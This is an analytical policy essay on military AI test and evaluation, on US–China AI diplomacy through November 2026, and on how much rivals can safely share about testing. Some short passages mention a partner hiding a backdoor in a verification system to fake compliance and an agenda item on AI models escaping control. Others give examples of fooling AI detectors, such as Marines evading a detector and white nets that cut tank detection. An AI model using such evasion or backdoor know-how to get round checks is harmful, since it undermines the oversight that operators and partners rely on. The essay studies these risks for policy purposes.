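# What rival states could share about military AI safety, from principles to test data

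## What military AI testing involves and what rivals already discuss

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to analyse intelligence, recommend targets, guide vehicles and run routine office work. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes this range of uses in its discussion of the United States and China. When such a system fails, it can kill civilians or its owner's troops. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the other side may also mistake a malfunction for an attack. So each rival has some stake in how carefully the other tests its systems, even though neither wants the other's systems to work better.

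Military AI assurance is the evidence and procedures a military uses to satisfy itself that an AI system will behave as intended in the conditions of its use. Most of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, meaning the trials, measurements and analysis done before and after a system reaches the troops. Assurance also includes legal review, operator training and rules about who may switch the system on.

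### Testing a drone that recognises vehicles

A small reconnaissance drone might carry a camera and a model that picks out tanks in the video. Developers train the model on many thousands of labelled images. In use, the model gives each object in view a score between 0 and 1, and the software reports a tank whenever the score passes a threshold the designers chose. Lowering the threshold detects more tanks but also misidentifies more tractors as tanks.

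Developers of a drone that spots tanks first run its model on labelled images kept out of the training set and count the missed tanks and false alarms. Engineers then load the model onto the drone's real processor and camera, because vibration, heat and video compression alter the picture. Simulation lets them try scenes that would be slow or dangerous to stage. After that, soldiers fly the drone over a range with real vehicles, smoke, camouflage nets and radio jamming, while testers check whether its reports are right and watch what the crew does with them. Once the drone is in the field, units log its errors and send them back to the developers.

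These tests establish an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which testers have shown that the system works acceptably. For the drone, it might be "daylight, dry or light rain, below 500 metres, temperate farmland, these six types of vehicle". The drone may also work well over snow, but nobody has evidence that it does.

The envelope has to describe the surroundings as well as the machine, because the same model can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Suppose the model detects 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. On a battlefield where half of 10,000 vehicles are tanks, it flags 4,750 tanks and 50 other vehicles, so about 1% of its detections are wrong. On a road full of refugees where only 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are tanks, it flags 95 tanks and 99 other vehicles, so more than half of its detections are wrong.

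If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. (If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* times *p* is about 3.) Showing a failure rate under 1% therefore takes some 300 trials without a failure, and the result holds only for the conditions tested. Five kinds of terrain, four of weather, three times of day, four altitude bands and six vehicle types make 1,440 combinations, and 300 trials in each comes to 432,000 flights. No test range can run that many, so testers fly a sample of the combinations, use simulation for the rest, and judge which gaps matter.

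### Why learned systems are harder to test

Tests of conventional software leave gaps too, but engineers wrote its rules down. If an autopilot must hold the drone below 500 metres, testers can read the code that does it, try values on either side of the limit, and have decent grounds for trusting the values they did not try. The vehicle-recognition model has no line of code for "tank". Its behaviour comes from its training images, so a fault in those images carries over into the weapon. For example, if most of the tank pictures came from one desert exercise, the model may be using the sand in the background to identify tanks.

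A model can also fail abruptly outside the conditions it was tested in, and its confidence scores may not reflect the failure. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting model that had learned to find a missile viewed at an angle. When given images from a sensor looking almost straight down, the model was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence scores implied an accuracy of about 90%.

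Testing also has to account for updates. When an enemy repaints its vehicles or fields a new one, the developers retrain the model, and the new version performs better on those vehicles but perhaps worse on others. Strictly speaking, some of the earlier test evidence then describes a system that no longer exists. Rerunning every trial after each update would defeat the purpose of updating quickly, so someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

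Finally, enemies look for failures on purpose. Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how engineers spent several days training a detector on US Marines walking around, then asked eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded: two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. The engineers had tested the detector only on people walking normally. A statistical bound like the one above assumes that trials resemble use, and an opponent has every reason to behave differently from the people in the trials. This is also why militaries guard test results so closely. A list of the tricks that beat the detector is what its developers most need, but it would also show an enemy how to evade it.

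All of this takes time and money, which creates a temptation to make a safety cut, meaning a reduction in testing, review or safety margin made to field a system sooner or more cheaply. One example would be dropping the drone's winter trials to meet a spring deadline. Such a cut can be reasonable in a war, when a late drone can lead to more deaths than a poorly tested one. But rivals and other outsiders can do little more than guess whether a cut was made, because a drone that skipped its winter trials looks just like one that passed them.

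### Official US–China contact on AI, 2023 to 2026

Rivals already use confidence-building measures to reduce guesswork of this sort. These are usually voluntary steps, such as notifications or briefings, meant to reduce misperception without limiting their forces. Lonergan classes the current US–China arrangements on AI as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and do not change the balance of AI power. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1, and unofficial talks between experts and former officials Track 2. The history that follows covers only Track 1.

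In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would talk about the risks of AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to US technology restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint document. No second round followed before Biden left office. In November 2024, the two presidents did agree on one narrow point, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the US readout that Lonergan quotes. The statement does not cover how either country tests the software that feeds warnings and options to the people making that decision.

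Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held three summits in 2026. The first, in Beijing in May, led to a trade council, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In September, the two countries held a separate session on AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the New York session, according to a Chinese financial news report, 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

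Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. The governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House announced the same measures but called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House did not specify which incidents would count. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

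### What happened in November 2026

The leaders met again, but it is much less clear whether the AI dialogue took place. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent predicted that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) on 24 November, after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced since then that a session took place. It could have happened quietly, or the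 two sides may count the summit conversation as the exchange.

Accounts of that conversation, on 19 November, do not match well. According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. In the official Chinese account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. That account does not mention weapons or a session of the dialogue.

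The military part comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November, back in Washington, that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He ranked the agreement among the trip's major achievements. According to a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the pledge both as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and as barring AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". A drone strike on a single truck falls under the first version but probably not the second. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). For now, the pledge is best treated as one official's description of an understanding that the Chinese account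 describes in much more general terms.

Even under a firm version of the pledge, militaries would still need to test the information the human gets, because human control is only about as good as that information. A person watching the drone's screen sees a box around a vehicle and a score of 0.9. If the score means little outside the conditions that testers tried, as with the Air Force's missile detector, the person approves the error.

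### Whether the dialogue covers military systems

Neither government has said explicitly whether military systems are covered. The Chinese announcement's phrase "AI-related risks and benefits" does not exclude them. The US officials who proposed the incident mechanism in New York described it, according to Lonergan, as a way to give notice of AI-related national security incidents.

The agenda items that Bessent listed concern checks on advanced models before release, human authority over consequential decisions, and notice of serious incidents involving either country's "SI models". China had also announced the incident channel, but its public summary did not list the other two items, as EconoTimes noted. The fullest Chinese preview came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. The account had spoken to a person involved in the Chinese negotiations and to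 leading participants in Track 2 talks. Its list, in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, does not mention weapons and has three directions: common grades of AI risk, rules for reporting cases where a model escapes control, and a wider international setting for the discussion.

The US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier for economic affairs lead the dialogue, which began within trade negotiations. Contact between the armed forces seems to be handled separately. At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists apart from the AI incident channel. Other forums, including the 2026 summit on responsible military AI, explicitly address military AI, but they are multilateral.

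The dialogue is most likely about frontier commercial models, with military use covered only by a principle the leaders have voiced and not by technical work. Such a dialogue would fit the drone poorly, because the drone's recognition model is small and specialised, nobody would call it super intelligence, and "before release" has no obvious meaning for a system that a military never releases. But armed forces also adopt general-purpose commercial models, so a shared way of testing those could reach military users indirectly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could hold up even that.

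## Six levels of sharing and what each can reveal

A state that wants to show a rival how it tests its vehicle-spotting drone could hand over a page of policy or let the rival's engineers fly the drone. The six levels of sharing are kinds of material along this range, ordered roughly from general to specific. The sample items below all concern the drone's performance over snow, which is outside the operating envelope described earlier.

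| Level | What the rival receives | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Principles and policy documents | What the armed forces require or forbid | A rule that units need a general's written waiver to use the drone in untested conditions |
| 2. Development processes | Who does which work, in what order, and who can stop it | A chart showing that a test team outside the project office must approve each new version after winter trials |
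| 3. Evaluation methods | How testers produce and score a result | Instructions for choosing snow scenes, setting the number of flights and counting errors |
| 4. Software tools | Code that carries out or supports the tests | A program that adds artificial snow to images and scores the model on them |
| 5. Data | Test inputs and results, including failure records | 5,000 labelled images of vehicles in snow, with a log of every tank the model missed |
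| 6. Hands-on access | A chance for the rival's own people to watch or operate the system | A visit in which foreign engineers attend a winter trial and run their own images through the model |

Real documents mix these levels, so classifying them requires some rules. A process description covers who must hold winter trials and who can block a version that fails them, while a method covers how to run and score the trials. A method counts as a tool once it comes with code the receiver can run instead of having to write its own. A test report that contains both a method and its results belongs with data, because the risk usually comes from the more specific content. Handing over the trained model counts as hands-on access, since the receiver can then run it as often as it likes.

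This scale is an analytic device that no government or standards body has adopted, and earlier writers arranged the options more loosely. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie and Kania (2019) proposed steps that the United States, China and Russia might take together. The short version, CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, starts with common definitions and joint reviews of published research, followed by unofficial talks and shared test methods, then perhaps talks between militaries and the transfer of techniques that prevent accidents. The steps run roughly from politically easy to politically hard, and the list does not separate what is shared from who meets.

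*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), moves from broad confidence-building measures to ones aimed at particular risks. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a poll in which veterans of official US–China dialogues and participants in unofficial Track 2 talks scored twelve possible topics for feasibility and value. This section sorts by the material that changes hands instead of by topic or diplomatic difficulty, because that makes it easier to ask what the receiver could do with each item.

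### Leakage and exposure

Capability leakage occurs when a disclosure helps the receiver make its own military systems more effective, and vulnerability exposure occurs when it helps the receiver defeat, deceive or evade the sender's systems. A single test report can cause either without the other, depending on which chapter the sender releases.

Suppose the report on the drone's winter trials has a chapter explaining how developers reduced false alarms by training the model on pairs of pictures of the same vehicle with and without snow. The share of other vehicles that the model mistakes for tanks fell from 1% to 0.1%, so on the refugee road in the earlier example, the drone would now wrongly flag about 10 vehicles instead of 99. Sharing this chapter causes leakage, because a rival that copies the technique may get a similar improvement, but it causes no exposure, because the rival learns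 nothing that would help it hide a tank from the sender's drone.

Another chapter records that a white net over the turret cuts the detection rate from 95% to 30%. If the rival sends out 20 tanks under white nets, it can expect the drone to report about 6 of them instead of 19. Its own drones are no better than before, so this is exposure without leakage. (The separation is not always so clean. If the rival trained its own detector in a similar way, the same net may fool it, and its developers now know what to fix.)

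The damage also depends on who receives the report. A rival with a better recognition model would gain little from the training chapter, but a militia with no drones could use the chapter on nets.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, made a similar distinction for unofficial US–China talks about advanced AI. They separate "proliferation", the spread of information about how to build more capable offensive or dual-use systems, from "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a rival learns, against a government's wishes, how capable that country's systems are. The second category is wider than vulnerability exposure because it includes cases where the rival learns of a strength. For example, a rival that learns a country excels at AI-enabled cyber defence may invest in better attacks or compete elsewhere. They add that a rival may take bolder hostile actions when it is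 less uncertain about the other side's capabilities.

Leakage is a particular problem for military testing because reliability is itself a military advantage. Imbrie and Kania wrote that cooperation could reduce accidents and miscalculation, but could also let competitors field AI systems more quickly and effectively.

Several methods from commercial AI show the same overlap, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, works for whatever values the trainers prefer. Developers can use an evaluation of a model's skill at cyberattacks to train models for cyberattacks. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. RAND also warns that "seatbelts and brakes" can help people drive faster. An army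 with a more reliable drone may start using it in situations it would previously have considered too risky.

A more hopeful article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that safety research and performance research are separate, so states can coordinate on security while limiting what they release about performance. That seems right for some parts of a system. For example, a lock that lets only authorised crews start the drone doesn't help it find tanks. It seems mostly wrong for the recognition model, because reducing false alarms protects the refugees but also makes the drone more useful for scouting.

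### How Bucknall and colleagues rate four research areas

A more systematic assessment appeared in April 2025. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, set out four risks that rivals run when they work together on technical AI safety:

- **Advancing the global frontier.** Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, and a state that wanted such a gain to itself would have to share it.
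- **Helping the rival more than oneself.** A leading state may narrow its own lead, either through the results or through the knowledge and resources that the rival picks up along the way.
- **Exposing sensitive information.** To estimate what AI-enabled cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- **Giving openings for harm.** A partner could plant a backdoor, meaning a hidden way to control or bypass a system, or misuse shared resources.

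The frontier and rival risks are both forms of capability leakage, but they differ in who benefits. Vulnerability exposure overlaps with the third risk, though Bucknall and colleagues were thinking more of other strategic technologies that a project might involve than of weak points in the AI system under test. Backdoors are neither leakage nor exposure, because the harm comes from what the partner puts in.

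The team then rated four research areas on each risk, in what they call a preliminary assessment. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

| Research area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing sensitive information | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
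| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as safety frameworks for developers or a common definition of an AI incident. They are the best suited to sharing because the partners mostly write down what everyone already knows. Partners can leave out topics that touch on national security, and nobody has to handle anyone else's system. The remaining worry is that states and companies could use standard-setting to favour their own interests, as they sometimes have before.

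Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a developer used in a training run. They reveal relatively little because confirming a claim takes less disclosure than an open-ended investigation. For example, checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, given both the model and the dataset, takes less disclosure than finding out what data the developer used. The partners can also agree beforehand on which facts to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states accept observation flights over their territory if the aircraft carries only certified sensors with a set resolution.

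Verification still rates slightly worse than protocols. Partners who design checks into computer chips may need to know a lot about each other's hardware, and inspectors in a data centre may notice which security systems protect it. A partner could also hide a backdoor in the verification system and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

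The main risk in sharing evaluations comes from elicitation techniques, which are used to get the best possible performance out of a model during a test. The instruction to "think step by step" improved language models' results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some products. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. The researchers see little opportunity for harm in jointly writing a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), but more in joint testing that gives a rival access to the model or the test systems. Infrastructure ranges from test software to shared computing clusters, and a cluster that runs safety experiments can also train other models. The researchers think general test software such as *Inspect*, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, probably reveals nothing sensitive about national infrastructure.

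These ratings give some support to the lower end of the six-level order. Protocols correspond roughly to levels 1 and 2, evaluations to level 3 and infrastructure partly to level 4, and the ratings worsen slightly in that order. Verification has no level of its own because it is a purpose that states could pursue with a document, a tool or a site visit. The upper levels are largely unrated, because Bucknall and colleagues treat test data and joint testing only as parts of evaluation and do not consider failure records from weapons.

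They also say that they did not investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a row of "minimal" ratings does not show that an exchange is worth having. They studied AI safety research in general, not military systems, and this matters most for the two areas rated best. Civilian researchers can write a useful protocol without including anything sensitive, but a protocol for testing a military drone concerns a sensitive system.

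Verification may suffer even more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* cautions that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons faces severe political challenges. Inspection is also difficult in practice because, unlike a data centre, a drone moves, and its crew can load a different model after the inspector leaves.

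*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, nevertheless cites the paper on areas where cooperation could benefit both competitors. Its examples are certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues considered evaluations one of the harder areas, but they did not advise against trying to cooperate on them.

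### Why items on the same level differ

Some items at a given level are far riskier to share than others, depending largely on how specific they are to a system now in the field. The formula for how many failure-free trials testers need is an evaluation method that any statistician could supply. A list of which of the drone's 1,440 combinations of conditions the testers chose to fly is also part of an evaluation method, but an enemy could use it to find conditions where there is little evidence of how the drone performs. Bucknall and colleagues similarly say that the risk of sharing a protocol depends on how much detail it contains. They also see promise in verification methods that don't require knowledge of a system's specifications.

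Sharing a safety feature is also riskier when the feature is hard to separate from the weapon. The drone's 500-metre altitude limit is a few lines in the autopilot, and an engineer can explain them without discussing how the drone recognises tanks. Its ability to tell when a picture is too unclear to judge comes from the recognition model, so explaining that ability means explaining the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that early permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, were simple enough to describe without giving away sensitive weapons information. According to a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), more complex nuclear safety technology required closer technical cooperation and more trust.

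Some safety work depends on tacit knowledge, which practitioners pick up through repeated contact rather than from documents. For example, a tester who has watched a hundred flights may notice that a tired crew has stopped checking the images and is approving every box on the screen. If the rival needs such experience to use a test manual, the manual alone reveals less. But for the exchange to succeed, the sender's testers may have to spend weeks with the rival's testers, and conversations are harder to control than documents. Guest and Williams point out that participants in a dialogue may reveal capabilities just by talking about which research areas their countries fund.

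How long shared information stays useful varies a lot, even within one report. The drone's weakness for white nets may last until the next retraining, while the resolution of its camera stays the same until the army replaces the camera. On leakage, RAND sees some truth in the argument that Chinese researchers will eventually find most of the same techniques anyway, but replies that a lead of only months could still be an important advantage, especially if AI progress speeds up. Exposure can do damage faster, because an enemy who attacks next week can exploit a weakness that developers won't fix for three weeks.

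Finally, some disclosures are easier to stop or undo. A sender cannot recall a file, but it can cancel the next visit. It can also let visitors submit images to a model on its own computers without giving them a copy of the model. Guest and Williams describe this arrangement, known as structured access, as a way to let people use an AI system without obtaining its code or weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). In this respect, level 6 can be safer than level 4.

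The sender can often undo an exposure by fixing the weakness, if it has time and the fault is in the software. It cannot undo leakage, because the rival's engineers will still know any useful technique they have learned.

### A harmless dataset and a revealing annex

If risk rose steadily with level, any dataset would be riskier than any policy document. Exceptions are easy to construct.

Suppose an army offers 5,000 labelled pictures of a tank that every country retired decades ago. A contractor took them with an ordinary commercial camera over a range open to the public, and the army has since deleted the model it trained on them. Although this is level 5 material, sharing it carries almost no risk once someone has checked the files for location data and for labelling instructions still in use. The pictures would do little to improve the rival's detectors, because nobody will meet the tank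 in battle, and they reveal nothing about how the current drone fails. However, they may also be of little use in showing whether that drone went through its winter trials.

The level 1 rule in the table requires units to get a waiver before using the drone in untested conditions. The rule itself is harmless, but its annex lists the conditions that require a waiver: snow deeper than ten centimetres, vehicles under heat-blocking sheets, and two or more jammers within five kilometres. A rival who reads the annex learns when the drone will probably stay on the ground and what equipment to buy to keep it there, even though the annex contains no code, images or test results.

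Even a statement of values can reveal something useful to an enemy. *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)* (Gupta, 2020), which summarizes a brief by Imbrie and Kania, suggests that states should understand how each of them weighs false positives against false negatives, because this would help them interpret each other's test results. But that weighing also sets the drone's reporting threshold. If an army discloses that it would rather miss ten tanks than misidentify one tractor, its enemy learns that making a tank look slightly like a tractor may be enough to disguise it.

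Guest and Williams found similar exceptions in commercial AI governance, which they otherwise consider fairly safe to discuss. If a developer mentions that it has started red-teaming its models (attacking them to look for problems) for some dangerous ability, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the models could have that ability. A sudden tightening of safeguards can suggest the same thing.

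So the scale mainly measures how close an item is to a working system, which is only loosely related to risk. Higher levels are still riskier on average, because failure logs and site visits usually concern equipment that is in service, while policies usually cover many systems at once. Higher-level items are also harder to make safe to share, because a failure log is of little use without the details of the failures, whereas a policy is still worth reading after an official deletes the list of conditions from the annex.

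## How sharing could reduce cuts to testing

A state that shares safety information accepts some leakage or exposure because it hopes its rival will test more carefully and have fewer accidents that hurt the sender. Whether sharing can achieve this depends on why the rival would cut its tests.

### Why rivalry shortens testing

In a 2021 CNAS paper on AI and stability, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre trace the pressure to cut testing to a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. A military that believes the other side is hurrying has some reason to hurry too, so fear of being second can cause the hasty deployments that both sides feared. They called this a "race to the bottom" on safety rather than an arms race, because military spending on AI was still modest in 2021.

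The pressure to cut testing is highest just before and during wars. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that competition may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. But militaries also want weapons that work, and their bureaucracies push for reliability.

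A small calculation shows when the fear of a rival tips the balance. Suppose two armies must each decide whether to put a drone through winter trials. An army that skips the trials expects to lose *A* from accidents. If it fields the drone before the rival, it gains *g*, and if the rival gets there first, it loses *l*. When both test or both skip, neither is ahead. An army that puts the probability of the rival skipping at *q* does better by testing when

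*A* > (1 − *q*) × *g* + *q* × *l*

The right-hand side is the value the army expects from speed, which is the head start it would gain over a rival that tests plus the lag it would avoid behind a rival that skips testing.

In an invented example, *A* = 4, *g* = 2 and *l* = 6. If an army is certain that its rival will test, it values speed at 2, which is less than *A*, so it tests too. If it is certain that its rival will skip testing, it values speed at 6, which is more than *A*, so it also skips. The tipping point is *q* = 0.5. Two such armies can both end up testing or both end up skipping, and if both skip, both bear the accidents and neither gets a head start. If *A* is 1, an army skips testing whatever it believes about its rival, and if *A* is 7, it always tests.

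### Evidence from the United States

The Pentagon has made at least one large cut to the staff who oversee its tests. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests. The office oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the deployment of weapons.

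The order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader in an office that had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. By then the cyber group had 9 of its original 10 posts, but the land warfare group had only 5 of its original 19. The office's oversight list fell from 265 weapons programmes to 173, and GAO found several causes for the drop.

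In August 2026, members of the two Armed Services Committees wrote to Hegseth to demand that he reverse the cuts. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), quotes GAO's finding that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Some of the remaining staff had taken on programmes in fields they did not know, and for about two months they lacked access to central test data that a contractor managed. The letter gives the starting number of civilian posts as 126 rather than 89, probably because of a different counting method. The signers are critics of the cuts who picked the worst findings, but those findings came from GAO. Former officials who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* saw a trade-off between faster fielding and independent oversight.

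The pressure on AI testing is more explicit. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. At ten flights a day, the 300 failure-free flights that the drone needs would take all 30 days for a single set of conditions. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

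On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which covers both testing and use. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Gallego's office. A week later, Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version compressed testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the secretary must by law notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The deadline for the rewrite was in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text.

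Responsible-AI practice seems to vary across the Pentagon's AI projects. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI tenets, which are non-binding guidance. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. However, most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

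Rivalry may explain only part of the cuts to testing. The January memo justifies speed by describing military AI as a race. The order to cut the test office relies more on efficiency, and the Pentagon expected it to save over $300 million a year. Officials who want a smaller bureaucracy might have made the same cut even without a rival.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of a race serves as a pretext for abandoning long-established safety standards. They point out that during the arms race with the Soviet Union, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr worked out methods for setting acceptable levels of risk. They also think lower standards could leave the United States worse off against China, because adversaries would exploit the resulting flaws. If so, the American estimate of *A* is too low, and better testing makes sense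 even without reassurance from a rival.

None of this evidence shows whether China or Russia has cut its tests. Horowitz and Scharre mention Chinese scholars who write about a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to control. They also cite a February 2020 article in which Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the People's Liberation Army called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI. These writings show that some Chinese experts share the worry about speed, but not how long the Chinese army tests a drone. The argument about wartime pressure predicts that Russian forces would shorten tests during the war in Ukraine, but it doesn't show that they did.

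### Making tests cheaper for the receiver

Suppose the sender shares its program for adding artificial snow to images, and the receiver can then finish its winter trials in two months instead of four. Skipping the trials now saves half as much time. If *g* and *l* also halve, to 1 and 3, speed is never worth more than 3, so an army with *A* at 4 runs the trials even if it is sure its rival won't.

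Sharing methods, tools and data (levels 3 to 5) helps most to reduce cuts to testing, because the receiver can use them directly. Process descriptions can also help. In December 2025, GAO argued that with better practices, the Pentagon's testers could help deliver weapons faster instead of finding problems late. One such practice is to involve testers early, which a rival could copy from a process chart.

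Sharing can reduce cuts to testing only if the receiver is skipping tests because they are slow or expensive, and only if it uses what it gets. The second condition is hard to meet. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had addressed none of the 13 recommendations in GAO's report by August 2026. If a military does not act on free advice from its own country's auditors, it may not act on a rival's manual either.

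A receiver may also use the saving to field a system sooner. The effect on safety depends on whether its deadline or its testing standard is fixed. If the drone has to be in the field by March regardless, tests that take less work let the army run more of them, and safety improves. If the army will field the drone as soon as it passes a set number of trials, it will finish those trials earlier. The drone is then no safer, and the sender has only helped its rival get it sooner. The Pentagon's 30-day target is closer to a fixed deadline, so shared tests of commercial models might improve safety there, provided that officials don't treat the tests as a blocker.

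### Warning of hazards the receiver has not met

Suppose the sender's testers find that frost on the lens makes the drone report tanks in empty fields. Without a warning, a rival that has never flown in frost might discover this during a border crisis. The warning raises the rival's estimate of how much it could lose by skipping winter trials. If *A* rises from 4 to 5, the rival keeps testing until it thinks there is a 75% chance that the other side is skipping tests, up from 50%.

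Failure records (level 5) serve this purpose best, and a test method that reveals the fault can do nearly as well. Even a one-line warning to "test for frost" has some value. But any of these helps only if the receiver didn't already know about the hazard and its own drone is also affected. In GAO's survey, officials on six of the ten projects had already identified risks in operational use, so ignorance is not always the problem.

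The receiver also has to believe the warning, but it may suspect that its rival invented the hazard to slow it down. It can check the claim about frost with a drone and a freezer. A warning about a rare interaction between two jammers would be much harder to check, and so easier to dismiss.

The more serious difficulty is that a receiver may field systems it would otherwise have held back. Suppose an army distrusts its drone in the cold and flies only 1,000 winter missions, of which 1%, or 10, end in a serious error. After the warning, its engineers fix the lens and the error rate drops to 0.4%, but commanders now feel confident enough to fly 3,000 missions, which produces 12 errors. At these rates, the warning reduces errors only if the army flies fewer than 2.5 times as many missions as before. Cheaper tests can have the same effect, and critics of nuclear safety aid similarly feared that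 it would encourage riskier postures.

### Reassuring a rival that the sender still tests

Reassurance is evidence that a rival is not gaining an advantage by skipping tests. It lowers *q*, the chance an army assigns to its rival skipping them. With the original numbers, an army that puts *q* at 70% values speed at 4.8 and skips its own trials. If evidence lowers *q* to 40%, the army values speed at only 3.6 and runs the trials. The army doesn't need to learn anything that improves its drone, so in principle leakage can be close to zero.

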